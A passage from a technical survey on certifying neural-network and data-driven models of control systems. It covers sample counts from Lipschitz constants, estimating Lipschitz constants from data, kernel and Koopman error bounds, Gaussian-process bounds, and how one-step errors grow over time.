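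The number of samples needed depends on $R/\delta$ as well as on the number of states. The simulated drone of Alsmeier and colleagues has only two states, height and vertical speed, but it needed 1,231,052 samples. Its height ranges over 60 m and the fill distance was 0.022, so $R/\delta$ was 2,700. The fill distance was this small partly because they allowed an error of 2 newtons at the samples out of a total of 3, which left 1 newton for the distance term. A network accurate to 0.5 newtons at the samples would have needed about a sixth as many samples.

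Local Lipschitz constants can also reduce the number of samples needed. When the reactor's MPC holds the feed at its upper or lower limit, its output does not change with the state, so the local constant is zero. The fill distance in those parts of the region could be $0.04/3.5 \approx 0.011$, which requires 13 times fewer samples. Alsmeier and colleagues list dividing the region this way as future work.

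Another way to save samples is to choose each one in the light of earlier results. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz studied how many evaluations it takes to find the maximum of a Lipschitz function $g$ of $d$ variables and certify it to accuracy $\epsilon$. The best possible number is nearly proportional to

$$\int \frac{dx}{(\max g - g(x) + \epsilon)^d}$$

so samples can be sparse where $g$ is far below its maximum. With the network's error as $g$, this helps if the error is large in a few places. It would help little for the reactor, where the error at every sample is already tiny compared with 0.05.

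### What the reactor bound rests on

The Lipschitz constant used for the network is a sound upper bound. Each weight matrix can stretch a vector by at most a certain factor, and multiplying these factors by the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions gives a limit for the whole network. Whenever a training step pushed this product above 3.5, the software scaled all the weight matrices down, and the final value was 3.4999. Such products are often higher than the true constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, notes that finding a tight bound is NP-hard even for simple networks. An overestimate increases the number of samples needed but doesn't invalidate the error bound.

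The controller's Lipschitz constant of 3.1531 is only an estimate. Alsmeier and colleagues computed it from finite differences at 10,000 states, which lie roughly 0.03 apart, five times the fill distance. If the controller is steeper somewhere between these states, the true constant is higher. Since the network fits the samples to within 0.0014, the error stays below 0.05 as long as the controller's constant is at most 4.58, 45 per cent above the estimate. The calculation does not rule out a larger constant, such as 5.

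The region is also an estimate. The guarantee applies to a set of states that the MPC never leaves, and Alsmeier and colleagues approximated this set with the coarse grid, whose points are 0.02 apart. (The argument that the closed loop stays in the set depends on how they designed the MPC.)

The theorem's last condition is that there is a sample within $\delta$ of the state at which the same constraints are active. As long as the set of active constraints stays the same, the MPC's output changes smoothly under standard conditions on the optimisation problem. Where the set changes, the output can have a corner, and if the problem is non-convex it can jump, for example from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a small fill distance does not ensure that such a sample exists.

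Corners alone do not affect the bound. Along each piece of the straight line from $x$ to $x^*$, the output changes by at most $L_f$ times the length of that piece, so the pieces add up to the same bound, provided that the whole line stays in the region. Jumps can break the bound, because the nearest sample may lie on the other side of the jump. Halving the fill distance would help if the boundary is nearly flat, because the half of the $\delta$-ball on the state's own side contains a ball of radius $\delta/2$, which must then contain a sample. In four dimensions this takes 16 times as many samples, about 100 million for the reactor, and it still fails for parts of the state space thinner than $\delta$.

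### Why samples cannot confirm a Lipschitz constant

The slope between two samples is the difference in output divided by the distance between the inputs. The true Lipschitz constant is at least as large as every such slope. A classical estimator, which Roman Strongin published in 1973, multiplies the largest slope in the data by a safety factor. According to Huang, most later methods for functions of unknown form extend this estimator.

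No finite number of samples can confirm a claimed Lipschitz constant, even if every measurement is exact, although two samples can refute it if the slope between them is larger. The function could spike between samples without changing the data, and a spike that rises by 1 over a distance of 0.0001 would make the constant around 10,000 or more. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) also notes that the data give no upper bound on the constant unless they cover every input. The paper instead constructs a lower confidence bound. Lowering the confidence level raises this bound, so it exceeds the true constant more often, but it remains an estimate.

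Slope measurements can bound the Lipschitz constant if the second derivative is known, from outside the data, to be at most $K$ in magnitude. For the torque rule, $K$ is 19.62. If an engineer measures the slope at 100 evenly spaced angles, every angle is within 0.0314 radians of a sample, so the largest slope anywhere exceeds the largest measured one by at most $19.62 \times 0.0314 \approx 0.62$. With a largest measured slope of 19.62, the constant is at most 20.24.

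With more inputs this becomes expensive. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, proved lower limits on the number of samples and gave an algorithm that reaches the best possible rate. Huang's thesis contains an explicit version for exact measurements. On a cube with sides of length $M$ in $d$ dimensions, guaranteeing an estimate to within $\epsilon$ takes at least

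$$\left(\frac{MK}{20\,\epsilon}\right)^{d}$$

evaluations. If $\epsilon$ is half a per cent of $MK$, that is $10^d$, or 10,000 for four inputs and 100 million for eight. The engineer also has to get $K$ from somewhere, and a controller with corners has no finite $K$.

Probabilistic bounds also require many more samples as the number of inputs grows. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) estimates the Lipschitz constant as the largest slope among $n$ random samples. It gives a probability of at most $3\exp(-n\kappa t^{2d-1})$ that this estimate misses the true constant by more than $t$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\kappa$ depends on $d$. Halving $t$ while keeping this probability bound the same takes 128 times as many samples for four inputs and 32,768 times as many for eight.

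*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) requires $\frac1\epsilon \ln\frac1\delta$ samples, however many inputs there are, where $\delta$ is now a probability. If both parameters are 0.001, about 6,900 samples are enough. But $\epsilon$ limits only the share of cases that are steeper than the estimate, so one case in a thousand may still be steeper by any amount, as at a narrow spike.

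#### What an underestimate does

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, measured the effect of a constant that is too low. Their simplest bound is the coverage bound with $L_N = L_f = L$ and with the distance taken separately for each state:

$$2L\,\|x - x^*\| + \text{noise}$$

A controller can use such a bound to act more cautiously far from the data. To tighten the bound, Ataei and colleagues build the network from two blocks, one made of ordinary layers with an enforced Lipschitz constant and the other of splines (piecewise polynomials) whose joints lie at selected data points. They bound the error of each block separately.

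They tested the tighter bound on the function $10\cos x$, whose constant is 10, with noise added to the data.

| Share of the constant used | Average bound | Test points outside the bound | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.98 | 1.5% | 0.583 |
| 50% | 2.32 | 6.6% | 0.582 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 44.5% | 0.582 |

The network's accuracy hardly changes from row to row, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal that the constant is wrong. The tightest bound fails almost half the time. Ataei and colleagues attribute the 1.5 per cent failure rate in the first row to the noise, which is normally distributed and therefore unbounded, whereas their theory assumes bounded noise. They acknowledge that, in practice, the constant is a numerical estimate from the training data.

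### The slope of the error itself

Adding the two constants gives a needlessly loose bound if the network follows the reference function closely. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the Lipschitz constant $L_e$ of the difference $f - N$, so the bound becomes $\epsilon_D + L_e\,\delta$. If $L_e$ were 0.2 for the reactor, compared with 6.65 for the sum of the two constants, the fill distance could be 0.2, half the width of the state box. But $L_e$ depends on the unknown function, so nobody can compute it from the network's weights.

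Knuth and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant of the error with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw many random pairs of points, record the largest slope of the error between any pair, and repeat this many times. As the number of pairs grows, the distribution of these maxima can approach a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit. If it does, that limit is the Lipschitz constant. They fit the distribution, test the fit, and add a margin so that the estimate exceeds the true constant with probability 0.975. Their planner needs three such constants, so all three estimates exceed the true values with probability $0.975^3 \approx 0.93$.

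| System | States and controls | Training samples | Samples for the constant | Estimate with margin | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state test system | 4 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 9 million | 1 million | 0.216 | 0.134 |
| Robot arm | 14 | 2,475 | 275 | 0.088 | 0.111 |

The method works for the quadrotor and the arm, which have far more inputs than the reactor, partly because the constants are small. It also doesn't need to cover the whole state space, because Knuth and colleagues trust the model only within a certain distance of the training points and plan paths that stay there. The resulting bounds can be close to the real error. In a second experiment with the arm, the largest deviation from the planned path was 0.107, just under the bound of 0.111.

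The evidence for the constants is much weaker than the figure of 0.975 suggests. Knuth and colleagues note that this probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely many pairs. Passing the test of fit means only that the data do not contradict the reverse Weibull distribution. For the arm, all the evidence comes from 275 samples in 14 dimensions, where a grid with just two points along each axis would have 16,384 points. The samples could easily miss a narrow steep region.

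### Removing one of the constants

Sometimes the reference function is itself a network. *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* (2022) bounds the worst error over a region by Lipschitz analysis or by computing sets of possible outputs, depending on what the engineer knows about the original system. In one of its examples, compression, a small network replaces a large one. The weights of both are available, so the engineer can compute a sound upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant.

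If a valid $L_f$ is available, the engineer can instead remove the network's constant from the bound. Each sample $(x_i, y_i)$ confines $f(x)$ to the interval $y_i \pm L_f\|x - x_i\|$, and the midpoint of the overlap of all these intervals differs from $f(x)$ by at most $L_f\,\delta$. For the reactor, $\delta$ could then be $0.05/3.1531 \approx 0.016$, which takes about 130,000 samples instead of 6.4 million, but the controller has to store the samples and search them at every step. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) gives a formula for a network that fits Lipschitz data with no training error and has the same Lipschitz constant as the target function. Both approaches still need evidence about $f$.

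### Noise and jumps

If measurement noise shifts each value by at most $\eta$, the coverage bound grows by $\eta$. The effect on the estimated Lipschitz constant is worse. With $\eta = 0.01$, noise alone can make two samples that are 0.006 apart differ by 0.02, which gives a false slope of 3.3, more than the Lipschitz constant of the reactor's MPC. The false slope grows without limit as the distance shrinks, and Knuth and colleagues point out that two different measurements at the same input lead to a division by zero.

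*Data-Driven Model Invalidation* corrects for bounded noise using the triangle inequality. In effect, it subtracts from each output difference the most that noise could have contributed, and adds to each input distance the most that noise could have hidden. The corrected slopes no longer grow without bound, and they are again lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. However, very close pairs, which are the most informative when measurements are exact, now provide almost no information. The correction also needs a valid $\eta$, which the engineer has to justify.

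A function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose the pendulum swings towards a hard stop at 2 radians per second and rebounds at 1 radian per second. From one starting angle it hits the stop just before the end of a time step, but from slightly further back it does not reach the stop in time. The velocities at the end of the step differ by 3 radians per second. A network with continuous activations computes a continuous function, so however much data it is trained on, its error near this boundary must come arbitrarily close to 1.5 radians per second or exceed it.

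At a jump, the largest slope between samples keeps growing as the samples move closer together. Samples 0.01 apart on either side of the boundary show a slope of 300, and samples 0.001 apart show 3,000. An engineer who sees this pattern should suspect a jump and, if possible, train a separate network for each side. A soft contact is not much easier to bound. A rubber stop with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre has a Lipschitz constant, but bounding the contact force to within 50 newtons requires a sample within half a millimetre of every position.

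If a function never decreases when an input increases, a one-sided bound on it needs no Lipschitz constant, and the function can have jumps. At any $x$, the function is no larger than its value at any sample whose inputs are all at least as large as those of $x$, so the smallest of these values is a valid upper limit. Gauffriau and colleagues can therefore train their overestimating networks for such functions even on a fixed dataset.

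Gauffriau and colleagues tried this on an aircraft simulation with six inputs, whose output decides whether the aircraft may safely take a certain action. An overestimate only makes the aircraft take the action less often. An ordinary network trained on 150,000 grid points had a root-mean-square error of 3.3, but its output was too low in about a third of the tests. The output of the network with the guarantee was never too low, but its error was 309. With six inputs, 150,000 points give only about seven along each axis, so the upper limit for each box can be far above the function's value elsewhere in the box. They also trained an ordinary network on outputs raised by 300. Its output was never too low in the tests either, and its error was 303, so the network with the guarantee had an error about 2 per cent larger.

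## Bounding the error with kernel and Koopman models

The Lipschitz bound needed six million samples for the reactor because it assumes so little about the function. A plant's laws of motion are often smooth, and a bound that uses this smoothness can require fewer samples. The most developed theory of this kind covers models that are linear in features chosen beforehand, such as powers and products of the state variables. Fitting such a model is a least-squares problem with a formula for its exact solution, so there is no error from imperfect optimisation to bound. The remaining errors come from the choice of features and the limited data, and theorists can analyse each separately.

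### A nonlinear system in linear form

In the 1930s Bernard Koopman proposed to describe a system through functions of its state, called observables. If the system moves from $x$ to $F(x)$ in one step, the Koopman operator $\mathcal K$ turns an observable $g$ into a new observable:

$$(\mathcal K g)(x) = g(F(x))$$

The Koopman operator turns a function $g$ of the state into a new function whose value at the current state is the value $g$ will have one step later. The operator is linear even if the dynamics $F$ are not, because the next value of $g + h$ is the next value of $g$ plus the next value of $h$. However, it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions, whereas $F$ acts on a few numbers.

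Sometimes a few observables are enough. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, give an example with two variables. Without its input, it is

$$x_1^+ = x_1 + x_2^2, \qquad x_2^+ = 0.9\,x_2$$

where the plus sign marks the value after one step. Add $x_2^2$ as a third feature. Its next value is $0.81\,x_2^2$, so all three features follow a linear rule:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_2^2 \end{pmatrix}^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_2^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

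If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the features go from $(1, 2, 4)$ to $(5, 1.8, 3.24)$, exactly as in the nonlinear system.

Extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD) finds such a matrix from data. The engineer chooses a dictionary of $M$ features $\Psi = (\psi_1, \dots, \psi_M)$, measures pairs of a state $x_j$ and its successor $y_j$, and computes the matrix $K$ that minimises

$$\sum_j \|\Psi(y_j) - K\,\Psi(x_j)\|^2$$

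In the example, three pairs recover the matrix exactly, as long as their feature vectors are linearly independent.

The example works because the dictionary is invariant: the next value of every feature is a linear combination of the same features. Few systems allow this. If the second equation were $x_2^+ = 0.9x_2 - 0.1x_2^3$, the next value of $x_2^2$ would contain $x_2^4$ and $x_2^6$, whose next values would contain still higher powers, so the list of features would never end. In their survey, Strässer and colleagues note that many papers on Koopman-based control assume an invariant dictionary, although real systems hardly ever have one.

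### Projection error and estimation error

Suppose the engineer leaves out $x_2^2$ and uses the features 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. The average of $x_2^2$ over this square is 1/3, so the best available prediction of $x_1^+$ is $x_1 + 1/3$. It is wrong by 2/3 at the edges where $x_2 = \pm 1$, and its root-mean-square error is 0.30. This error, called the projection error, depends only on the dictionary, so more data cannot reduce it.

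Estimation error comes from finite data. With 100 random states, the fitted constant typically differs from 1/3 by about 0.03, and this difference shrinks with more samples.

Mezić and colleagues detect projection error by fitting one matrix that predicts forwards in time and another that predicts backwards. If the dictionary is invariant, the matrices are inverses of each other. Otherwise, their mismatch gives the largest relative projection error over all combinations of features. For the reduced dictionary, with many evenly spread samples, this error is 46 per cent. *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (2026) uses the part of an observable that moves outside the dictionary to compute error bounds for predictions. The mismatch measures only an average error, as do these bounds when they use a mean-square norm.

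#### How much data the estimate needs

Nüske, Peitz and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-data error bounds for Koopman-based prediction and control*, bounded the estimation error. Let $K_\infty$ be the matrix that EDMD would find with unlimited data and $\hat K$ the one it finds with $m$ samples. Then

$$P\big(\|\hat K - K_\infty\|_F \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta \qquad \text{if } m \text{ is at least of order } \frac{M^2}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

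where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With 10 features, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is a million samples, times a constant.

The entries of the two estimated $M \times M$ matrices are averages over the samples. The variance of each average falls as $1/m$, and Chebyshev's inequality uses this variance to bound the failure probability. The formula contains $M^2$ because each of a matrix's $M^2$ entries is allowed a failure probability of only $\delta/M^2$.

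The constant can be large because it contains the sum of the variances of all the entries. If these variances are similar in size, the required number of samples actually grows as $M^4$. Applying the same argument to the sum of the squared errors would bring this back to $M^2$. EDMD also has to invert the matrix $C$ of average products between features. If two features are almost the same, such as $x$ and $\sin x$ near zero, $C$ is nearly singular and its inverse is very large. For small $\epsilon$, doubling the norm of $C^{-1}$ multiplies the required number of samples by sixteen. *Error bounds for kernel-based approximations of the Koopman operator* (2023) tested similar bounds on a system where every quantity in the bounds is known. The bound on one of the averaged matrices was accurate, but the bounds on the prediction were "still far too conservative", which the paper attributes to this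 inversion.

The samples may be independent or come from one long trajectory, provided that the correlation between points on the trajectory decays exponentially with the time between them. *Improved error bounds for Koopman operator and reconstructed trajectories approximations* (Olguín, Osses and Ramírez, 2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality instead of Chebyshev's. For bounded quantities, this replaces the factor $1/\delta$ with a logarithm, so for $\delta = 10^{-6}$ a factor of a million becomes about 15. The error still falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

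Nüske and colleagues' theorem does not cover the projection error. With the features 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$, it guarantees that the fitted constant approaches 1/3, but this model is still wrong by 2/3 at the edge of the square. The model's error can therefore be much larger than $\epsilon$.

### A uniform bound from kernels

Kernel EDMD avoids a hand-picked dictionary by placing one feature at every data point. A kernel is a function $k(x,y)$ of two points. With $r = \|x-y\|$, one of the Wendland kernels is

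$$k(x,y) = (1-r)^4(4r+1) \ \text{ for } r < 1, \qquad k(x,y) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

which is a smooth bump around $y$. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Its norm $\|f\|_{\mathbb H}$ is large for functions that are large or rough.

To predict an observable $\psi$, the method interpolates $\psi$ with bumps at the data points, evaluates the result at the measured successors, and interpolates those values in turn. Interpolation is exact at the data points. Between them, its error depends on the fill distance $h$, the largest distance from any state to its nearest data point. (The survey's displayed formula instead takes the largest distance between any two data points, which does not shrink as the engineer adds data.)

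Köhne, Philipp and colleagues (2024), in *L∞-error bounds for approximations of the Koopman operator*, proved the first pointwise bounds for this method. In the version that Bold, Schaller and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel EDMD for data-driven nonlinear Koopman MPC with stability guarantees*, state for Wendland kernels, there are constants $C$ and $h_0$ such that for every $h \le h_0$

$$\max_x\ |\psi(F(x)) - \hat\psi^+(x)| \le C\,h^{k+1/2}\,\|\psi\|_{\mathbb H}$$

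where $\hat\psi^+$ is the prediction and $k$ is now the smoothness degree of the kernel, which is 1 in the example above. The bound covers projection and estimation error together, and it involves no probability.

The second interpolation works only if $\psi(F(x))$, as a function of $x$, belongs to the same kind of space as $\psi$. The proof therefore needs an invariant function space of infinite dimension, which is much easier to obtain than an invariant finite dictionary. According to the survey, the space is invariant if the flow map $F$ has more than $n/2$ continuous derivatives, where $n$ is the number of states. Bold and colleagues require somewhat more, $(n+1)/2 + k$ rounded up.

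A smoother kernel makes the error bound shrink faster as samples are added, but it requires a smoother plant. The table shows by what factor the number of evenly spread samples must grow to halve each bound.

| States | Lipschitz, $h$ | Kernel with $k=1$, $h^{1.5}$ | Kernel with $k=3$, $h^{3.5}$ | Derivatives needed for $k=1$ and $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 and 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 4 and 6 |
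| 12 | 4,096 | 256 | 11 | 8 and 10 |

A pendulum easily meets these conditions. A pendulum that hits a hard stop does not, since its flow map jumps.

This proof does not work with the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-r^2/2)$, which is among the most common in machine learning. The survey reports that with this kernel, the Koopman operator is bounded on the RKHS only if the dynamics are affine (linear plus a constant).

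The theorem also doesn't give values for $C$ or $h_0$. Both depend on the region, and $C$ also depends on how much the unknown $F$ can roughen an observable. Without these values, an engineer can predict how much the bound will improve with more data, but cannot compare it with a tolerance such as the shuttle's 0.23 m/s². Strässer and colleagues acknowledge in the survey that such bounds may be hard to compute for unknown systems and recommend using them as qualitative guidance.

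The method is also hard to apply to large datasets because it inverts a matrix with one row and one column per data point. For the reactor's 6.4 million points, storing this matrix in full would take about 330 terabytes. Mezić and colleagues point to approximations that handle millions of points, but these change the model and so need their own error analysis. The matrix is also nearly singular when data points lie very close together. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix stabilises the computation, and Bold and colleagues cite a separate bound for this case.

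*Koopman for stochastic dynamics* (2025) extends the kernel bounds to systems with random disturbances. For these systems, the Koopman operator gives the expected next value of an observable. This value has to be estimated by averaging repeated runs, so the bound becomes probabilistic. The bound limits the error in the average, which can differ from the system's typical behavior. In the paper's example, a particle moves at random between two wells, and its expected position can lie on the hump between them, where the particle spends little time.

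### Adding the input

In Mezić and colleagues' full example, the input $u$ is added to $x_1$, and the three-feature model stays linear. If $u$ were added to $x_2$ instead, so that $x_2^+ = 0.9x_2 + u$, the next value of $x_2^2$ would be $0.81x_2^2 + 1.8\,x_2u + u^2$. No model of the form $A\Psi(x) + Bu$ contains the product $x_2u$. According to the survey, controllers based on such linear models often work well in practice but have no guarantee for the real system.

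A bilinear model adds the missing products:

$$\Psi(x^+) \approx A\,\Psi(x) + B_0u + \sum_i u_i B_i \Psi(x)$$

This form suits control-affine systems, in which the input enters the equations of motion linearly, as the pendulum's torque does. It still omits the $u^2$ term, but if the input acts for a short time $\Delta t$, its effect on $x_2$ is proportional to $\Delta t$, so the omitted term is of order $\Delta t^2$.

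The bilinear form also reduces the amount of data needed. Nüske and colleagues fit one model with no input and one for each input held at 1, then combine them. For a torque of 0.3, the combined model is the zero-torque model plus 0.3 times the difference between the unit-torque and zero-torque models. A plant with $m$ inputs therefore needs $m+1$ data sets, and the engineer does not have to sample every combination of state and input.

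#### A bound that vanishes at the set point

Bold and colleagues use kernels for the same class of plants, $x^+ = g_0(x) + G(x)u$. They group the measurements into clusters of radius $\rho$ around centres $x_i$, estimate $g_0$ and $G$ at each centre from measurements with different inputs, and interpolate between the centres. The error of the resulting model $\hat F$ satisfies

$$\|F(x,u) - \hat F(x,u)\| \le C_1\,h^{k-1/2}\,\text{dist}(x,\mathcal X) + C_2\,c\,\|K_{\mathcal X}^{-1}\|\,\rho$$

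where $\text{dist}(x,\mathcal X)$ is the distance to the nearest centre and $K_{\mathcal X}$ is the kernel matrix of the centres.

The factor $c$ depends partly on the inputs used to collect the data. Suppose the engineer measures the pendulum's next velocity under two torques, and each value is off by up to 0.001 because the two runs started from slightly different states. If the torques are 1.0 and 1.1 N m, the estimated effect of one newton metre can be off by $0.002/0.1 = 0.02$, but if they are −1 and 1 N m, it can be off by only $0.002/2 = 0.001$. *Excitation of control-affine systems and Koopman error bounds* (2025) studies how to choose inputs that tighten the bound.

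If every cluster has radius zero, the second term disappears. If the set point, meaning the state the controller should hold, is also one of the centres and lies at the origin, the distance to the nearest centre is at most $\|x\|$. The error is then at most $C_1h^{k-1/2}\|x\|$, which falls to zero at the set point. Schimperna, Worthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven model predictive control*, call a bound proportional if it has the form

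$$\|F(x,u) - \hat F(x,u)\| \le c_x\|x\| + c_u\|u\|$$

and use it to prove that a controller can reach the set point exactly instead of stopping near it.

A uniform bound can be tighter than the proportional bound far from the set point. With $c_x = 0.02$, no input and a uniform bound of 0.01, the proportional bound is smaller only within 0.5 of the set point. Reducing $c_x$ can also take a lot of data. For $k = 1$, $c_x$ shrinks as $\sqrt h$, so halving it requires dividing $h$ by four, which in four dimensions takes 256 times as many centres.

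A proportional bound requires the model to be exact at the set point. This is reasonable for a pendulum balancing upright, because upright is an equilibrium whatever the pendulum's weight. But a hovering drone's set point includes the thrust that balances its weight. If a new battery makes a 9.81-newton drone 5 per cent heavier, the old thrust is 0.49 newtons too low, and the model's error at the set point is no longer zero.

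*Kernel-based error bounds of bilinear Koopman surrogate models for nonlinear data-driven control* (Strässer, Schaller and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for a bilinear model with kernel features. The bound's constants approach zero as the data become denser, but only if the time step also shrinks fast enough, because the norm of the inverse kernel matrix grows with the number of points. The paper tests the model on a simulated room-temperature system with one state and 5 to 19 data points. A bilinear model with only the features $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ predicted the temperature more accurately, but there was no bound on its projection error.

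### The norm behind Gaussian-process bounds

Kernels can also bound the error in a single function, such as one component of $F$. If the measurements are exact, let $s$ be the function that interpolates them with the smallest RKHS norm, and let $B$ be an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function $f$. Then

$$|f(x) - s(x)| \le \sigma(x)\,\sqrt{B^2 - \|s\|_{\mathbb H}^2}, \qquad \sigma(x)^2 = k(x,x) - k_{\mathcal X}(x)^\top K_{\mathcal X}^{-1}k_{\mathcal X}(x)$$

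where $k_{\mathcal X}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the data points. The proof has two steps. The error $f - s$ is orthogonal to $s$, so its squared norm is $\|f\|^2 - \|s\|^2$. And a function that is zero at every data point can reach at most $\sigma(x)$ times its norm at $x$.

Gaussian-process regression, which treats the unknown function as random, gives the same prediction and reports $\sigma(x)$ as its standard deviation. With noisy measurements, a common bound is

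$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x), \qquad \beta = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I + K_{\mathcal X}/\lambda\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the prediction, $R$ is the limit on the size of the noise and $\lambda$ is the regularisation, which is also added to the diagonal of $K_{\mathcal X}$ in the formula for $\sigma$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the bound holds at all $x$ simultaneously. The engineer can compute every term from the data and the chosen kernel, except $R$ and the norm limit $B$.

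The error bound for the pendulum's torque rule depends heavily on $B$. With the kernel $\exp(-|x-y|)$ and exact measurements at 315 evenly spaced angles from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, about 0.02 radian apart, $\sigma$ is 0.1 midway between neighboring angles. The norm of $19.62\sin\theta$ for this kernel is $19.62\sqrt\pi \approx 34.8$, and the interpolant's norm is nearly as large. If $B$ is the exact norm, the bound at these midpoints is about 0.03 N m.

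Adding a spike of 2 N m midway between two measurements leaves the data unchanged but raises the smallest possible norm from 34.8 to $\sqrt{34.8^2 + (2/0.1)^2} \approx 40.1$. An engineer who sets $B$ at 40.1, only 15 per cent higher, gets a bound of 2 N m instead of 0.03. No measurement at these angles can determine which value is right. The formula for $f$ would, but an engineer who has it can certify the network directly.

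In 2021 Christian Fiedler, Carsten Scherer and Sebastian Trimpe pointed out that many implementations of Gaussian processes in safety-critical learning replaced the theoretical $\beta$ with a fixed number such as 2, which voids the guarantee. They derived bounds tight enough to use and extended them to cases where the engineer has chosen a slightly wrong kernel. These bounds still require a known $B$, which Fiedler and colleagues called a central obstacle to real use in 2024 because engineers have no practical way to derive $B$ from what they know about a plant.

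A different assumption can replace the norm bound $B$. In 2019 Armin Lederer, Jonas Umlauft and Sandra Hirche derived uniform error bounds that treat $f$ as a random draw from the Gaussian process. These bounds don't need $B$, but their probability is taken over functions drawn from that process, while the engineer has only one real plant. If the engineer has chosen the wrong process, the stated probability means little for that plant.

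Fiedler and colleagues' 2024 proposal bases safety on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, and uses the Gaussian process only to decide where to sample next. Engineers can often relate a Lipschitz constant to physical limits such as a maximum torque or stiffness, which is harder with an RKHS norm. But samples cannot confirm either the constant or the norm. Abdullah Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from data, and do so locally so that one rough part of the region does not loosen the bound everywhere. The two torque functions produce identical data at the 315 angles, so any such estimate needs a further assumption to rule out the spike.

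Kernel EDMD has the same problem in a less visible place. Its constant $C$ depends on the norm of $\psi(F(x))$, and $F$ is unknown.

### When a neural network chooses the features

A neural network can learn a small dictionary that suits the plant, whereas kernel EDMD needs a feature for every data point. But training the features is a non-convex problem, which reintroduces training error. Training can also find a useless solution in which every feature is zero everywhere. The linear model then predicts the features perfectly but contains no information about the plant, so training must also require that the features determine the state.

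Nüske and colleagues' bound assumes a dictionary fixed before the data arrive. If the network learns its features from the same samples used to fit the matrix, the features depend on those samples and the proof fails. The estimation bound applies again if the engineer trains the features on half of the data, freezes them, and fits the matrix on the other half.

The projection error has no such simple remedy. The kernel theorem bounds it because approximation theory describes how well bumps at known points interpolate a smooth function, but no comparable result covers the features a network learns. If the learned dictionary were invariant, the projection error would be zero, but a low training loss does not prove invariance. Mezić and colleagues mention invertible networks as one way to aim for it. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Data-Driven optimal control via Koopman operators and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman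 equations*, show that with an invariant dictionary and a number of samples of order $1/(\eta^2\delta)$, the error is at most $\eta\|x\|$ in the part of the model without input and at most $\eta$ in the part that multiplies the input, with probability $1-\delta$. They also derive bounds for dictionaries that are not invariant. For a plant with known equations, the engineer can instead certify the trained network as a whole, as Mathiesen and colleagues did with their autoencoder.

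### Open problems

The survey describes finite-data bounds for partial differential equations as far from solved. Modeling the temperature of a heated rod at 100 points gives a system with 100 states, and the kernel theorem would then require the flow map to have more than 50 derivatives. Even if the flow map were smooth enough, halving the bound with $k = 1$ would take about $10^{20}$ times as many samples.

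Measurement noise is another gap. Suppose the true rule is $x^+ = 0.9x$, the states have a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Least squares then converges to a factor of $0.9/1.09 \approx 0.83$, because noise in the input weakens the apparent relationship, and collecting more samples doesn't correct the error. The survey cites a proof that a method for noisy data converges with unlimited data and features, but the proof gives no rate, so it can't be used to calculate how many samples a given accuracy requires. The survey lists rigorous bounds with noisy measurements as an open challenge for Koopman-based control.

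The survey finds no complete analysis of the full error for linear models with inputs that use learned or eigenfunction-based dictionaries. The existing theory for bilinear models is also loose. In numerical tests, the guaranteed accuracy held with far less data than the theorems require. The survey suggests computing future bounds from the data collected.

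## Carrying a one-step error through time and changing inputs

Most of the bounds so far limit the error of a single evaluation, such as one predicted acceleration or one time step. A prediction over several seconds chains many evaluations, and each one after the first starts from a state that earlier errors have shifted. Whether the total error stays small depends on the plant as much as on the network.

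### Grönwall's inequality

Suppose the plant follows $\dot x = f(x)$ and the surrogate follows $\dot{\hat x} = N(\hat x)$ from the same starting state. In some region, the network's error is at most $\epsilon$ at every state and $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. The difference between the two velocities has two parts:

$$f(x) - N(\hat x) = \big[f(x) - f(\hat x)\big] + \big[f(\hat x) - N(\hat x)\big]$$

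Let $E = \|x - \hat x\|$ be the prediction error. The first bracket is at most $LE$, because the plant and the surrogate are by now in different states. The second is the network's own error, at most $\epsilon$. Therefore $\dot E \le LE + \epsilon$. Multiplying by $e^{-Lt}$ and integrating from 0 to $T$ gives

$$E(T) \le \frac{\epsilon}{L}\big(e^{LT} - 1\big)$$

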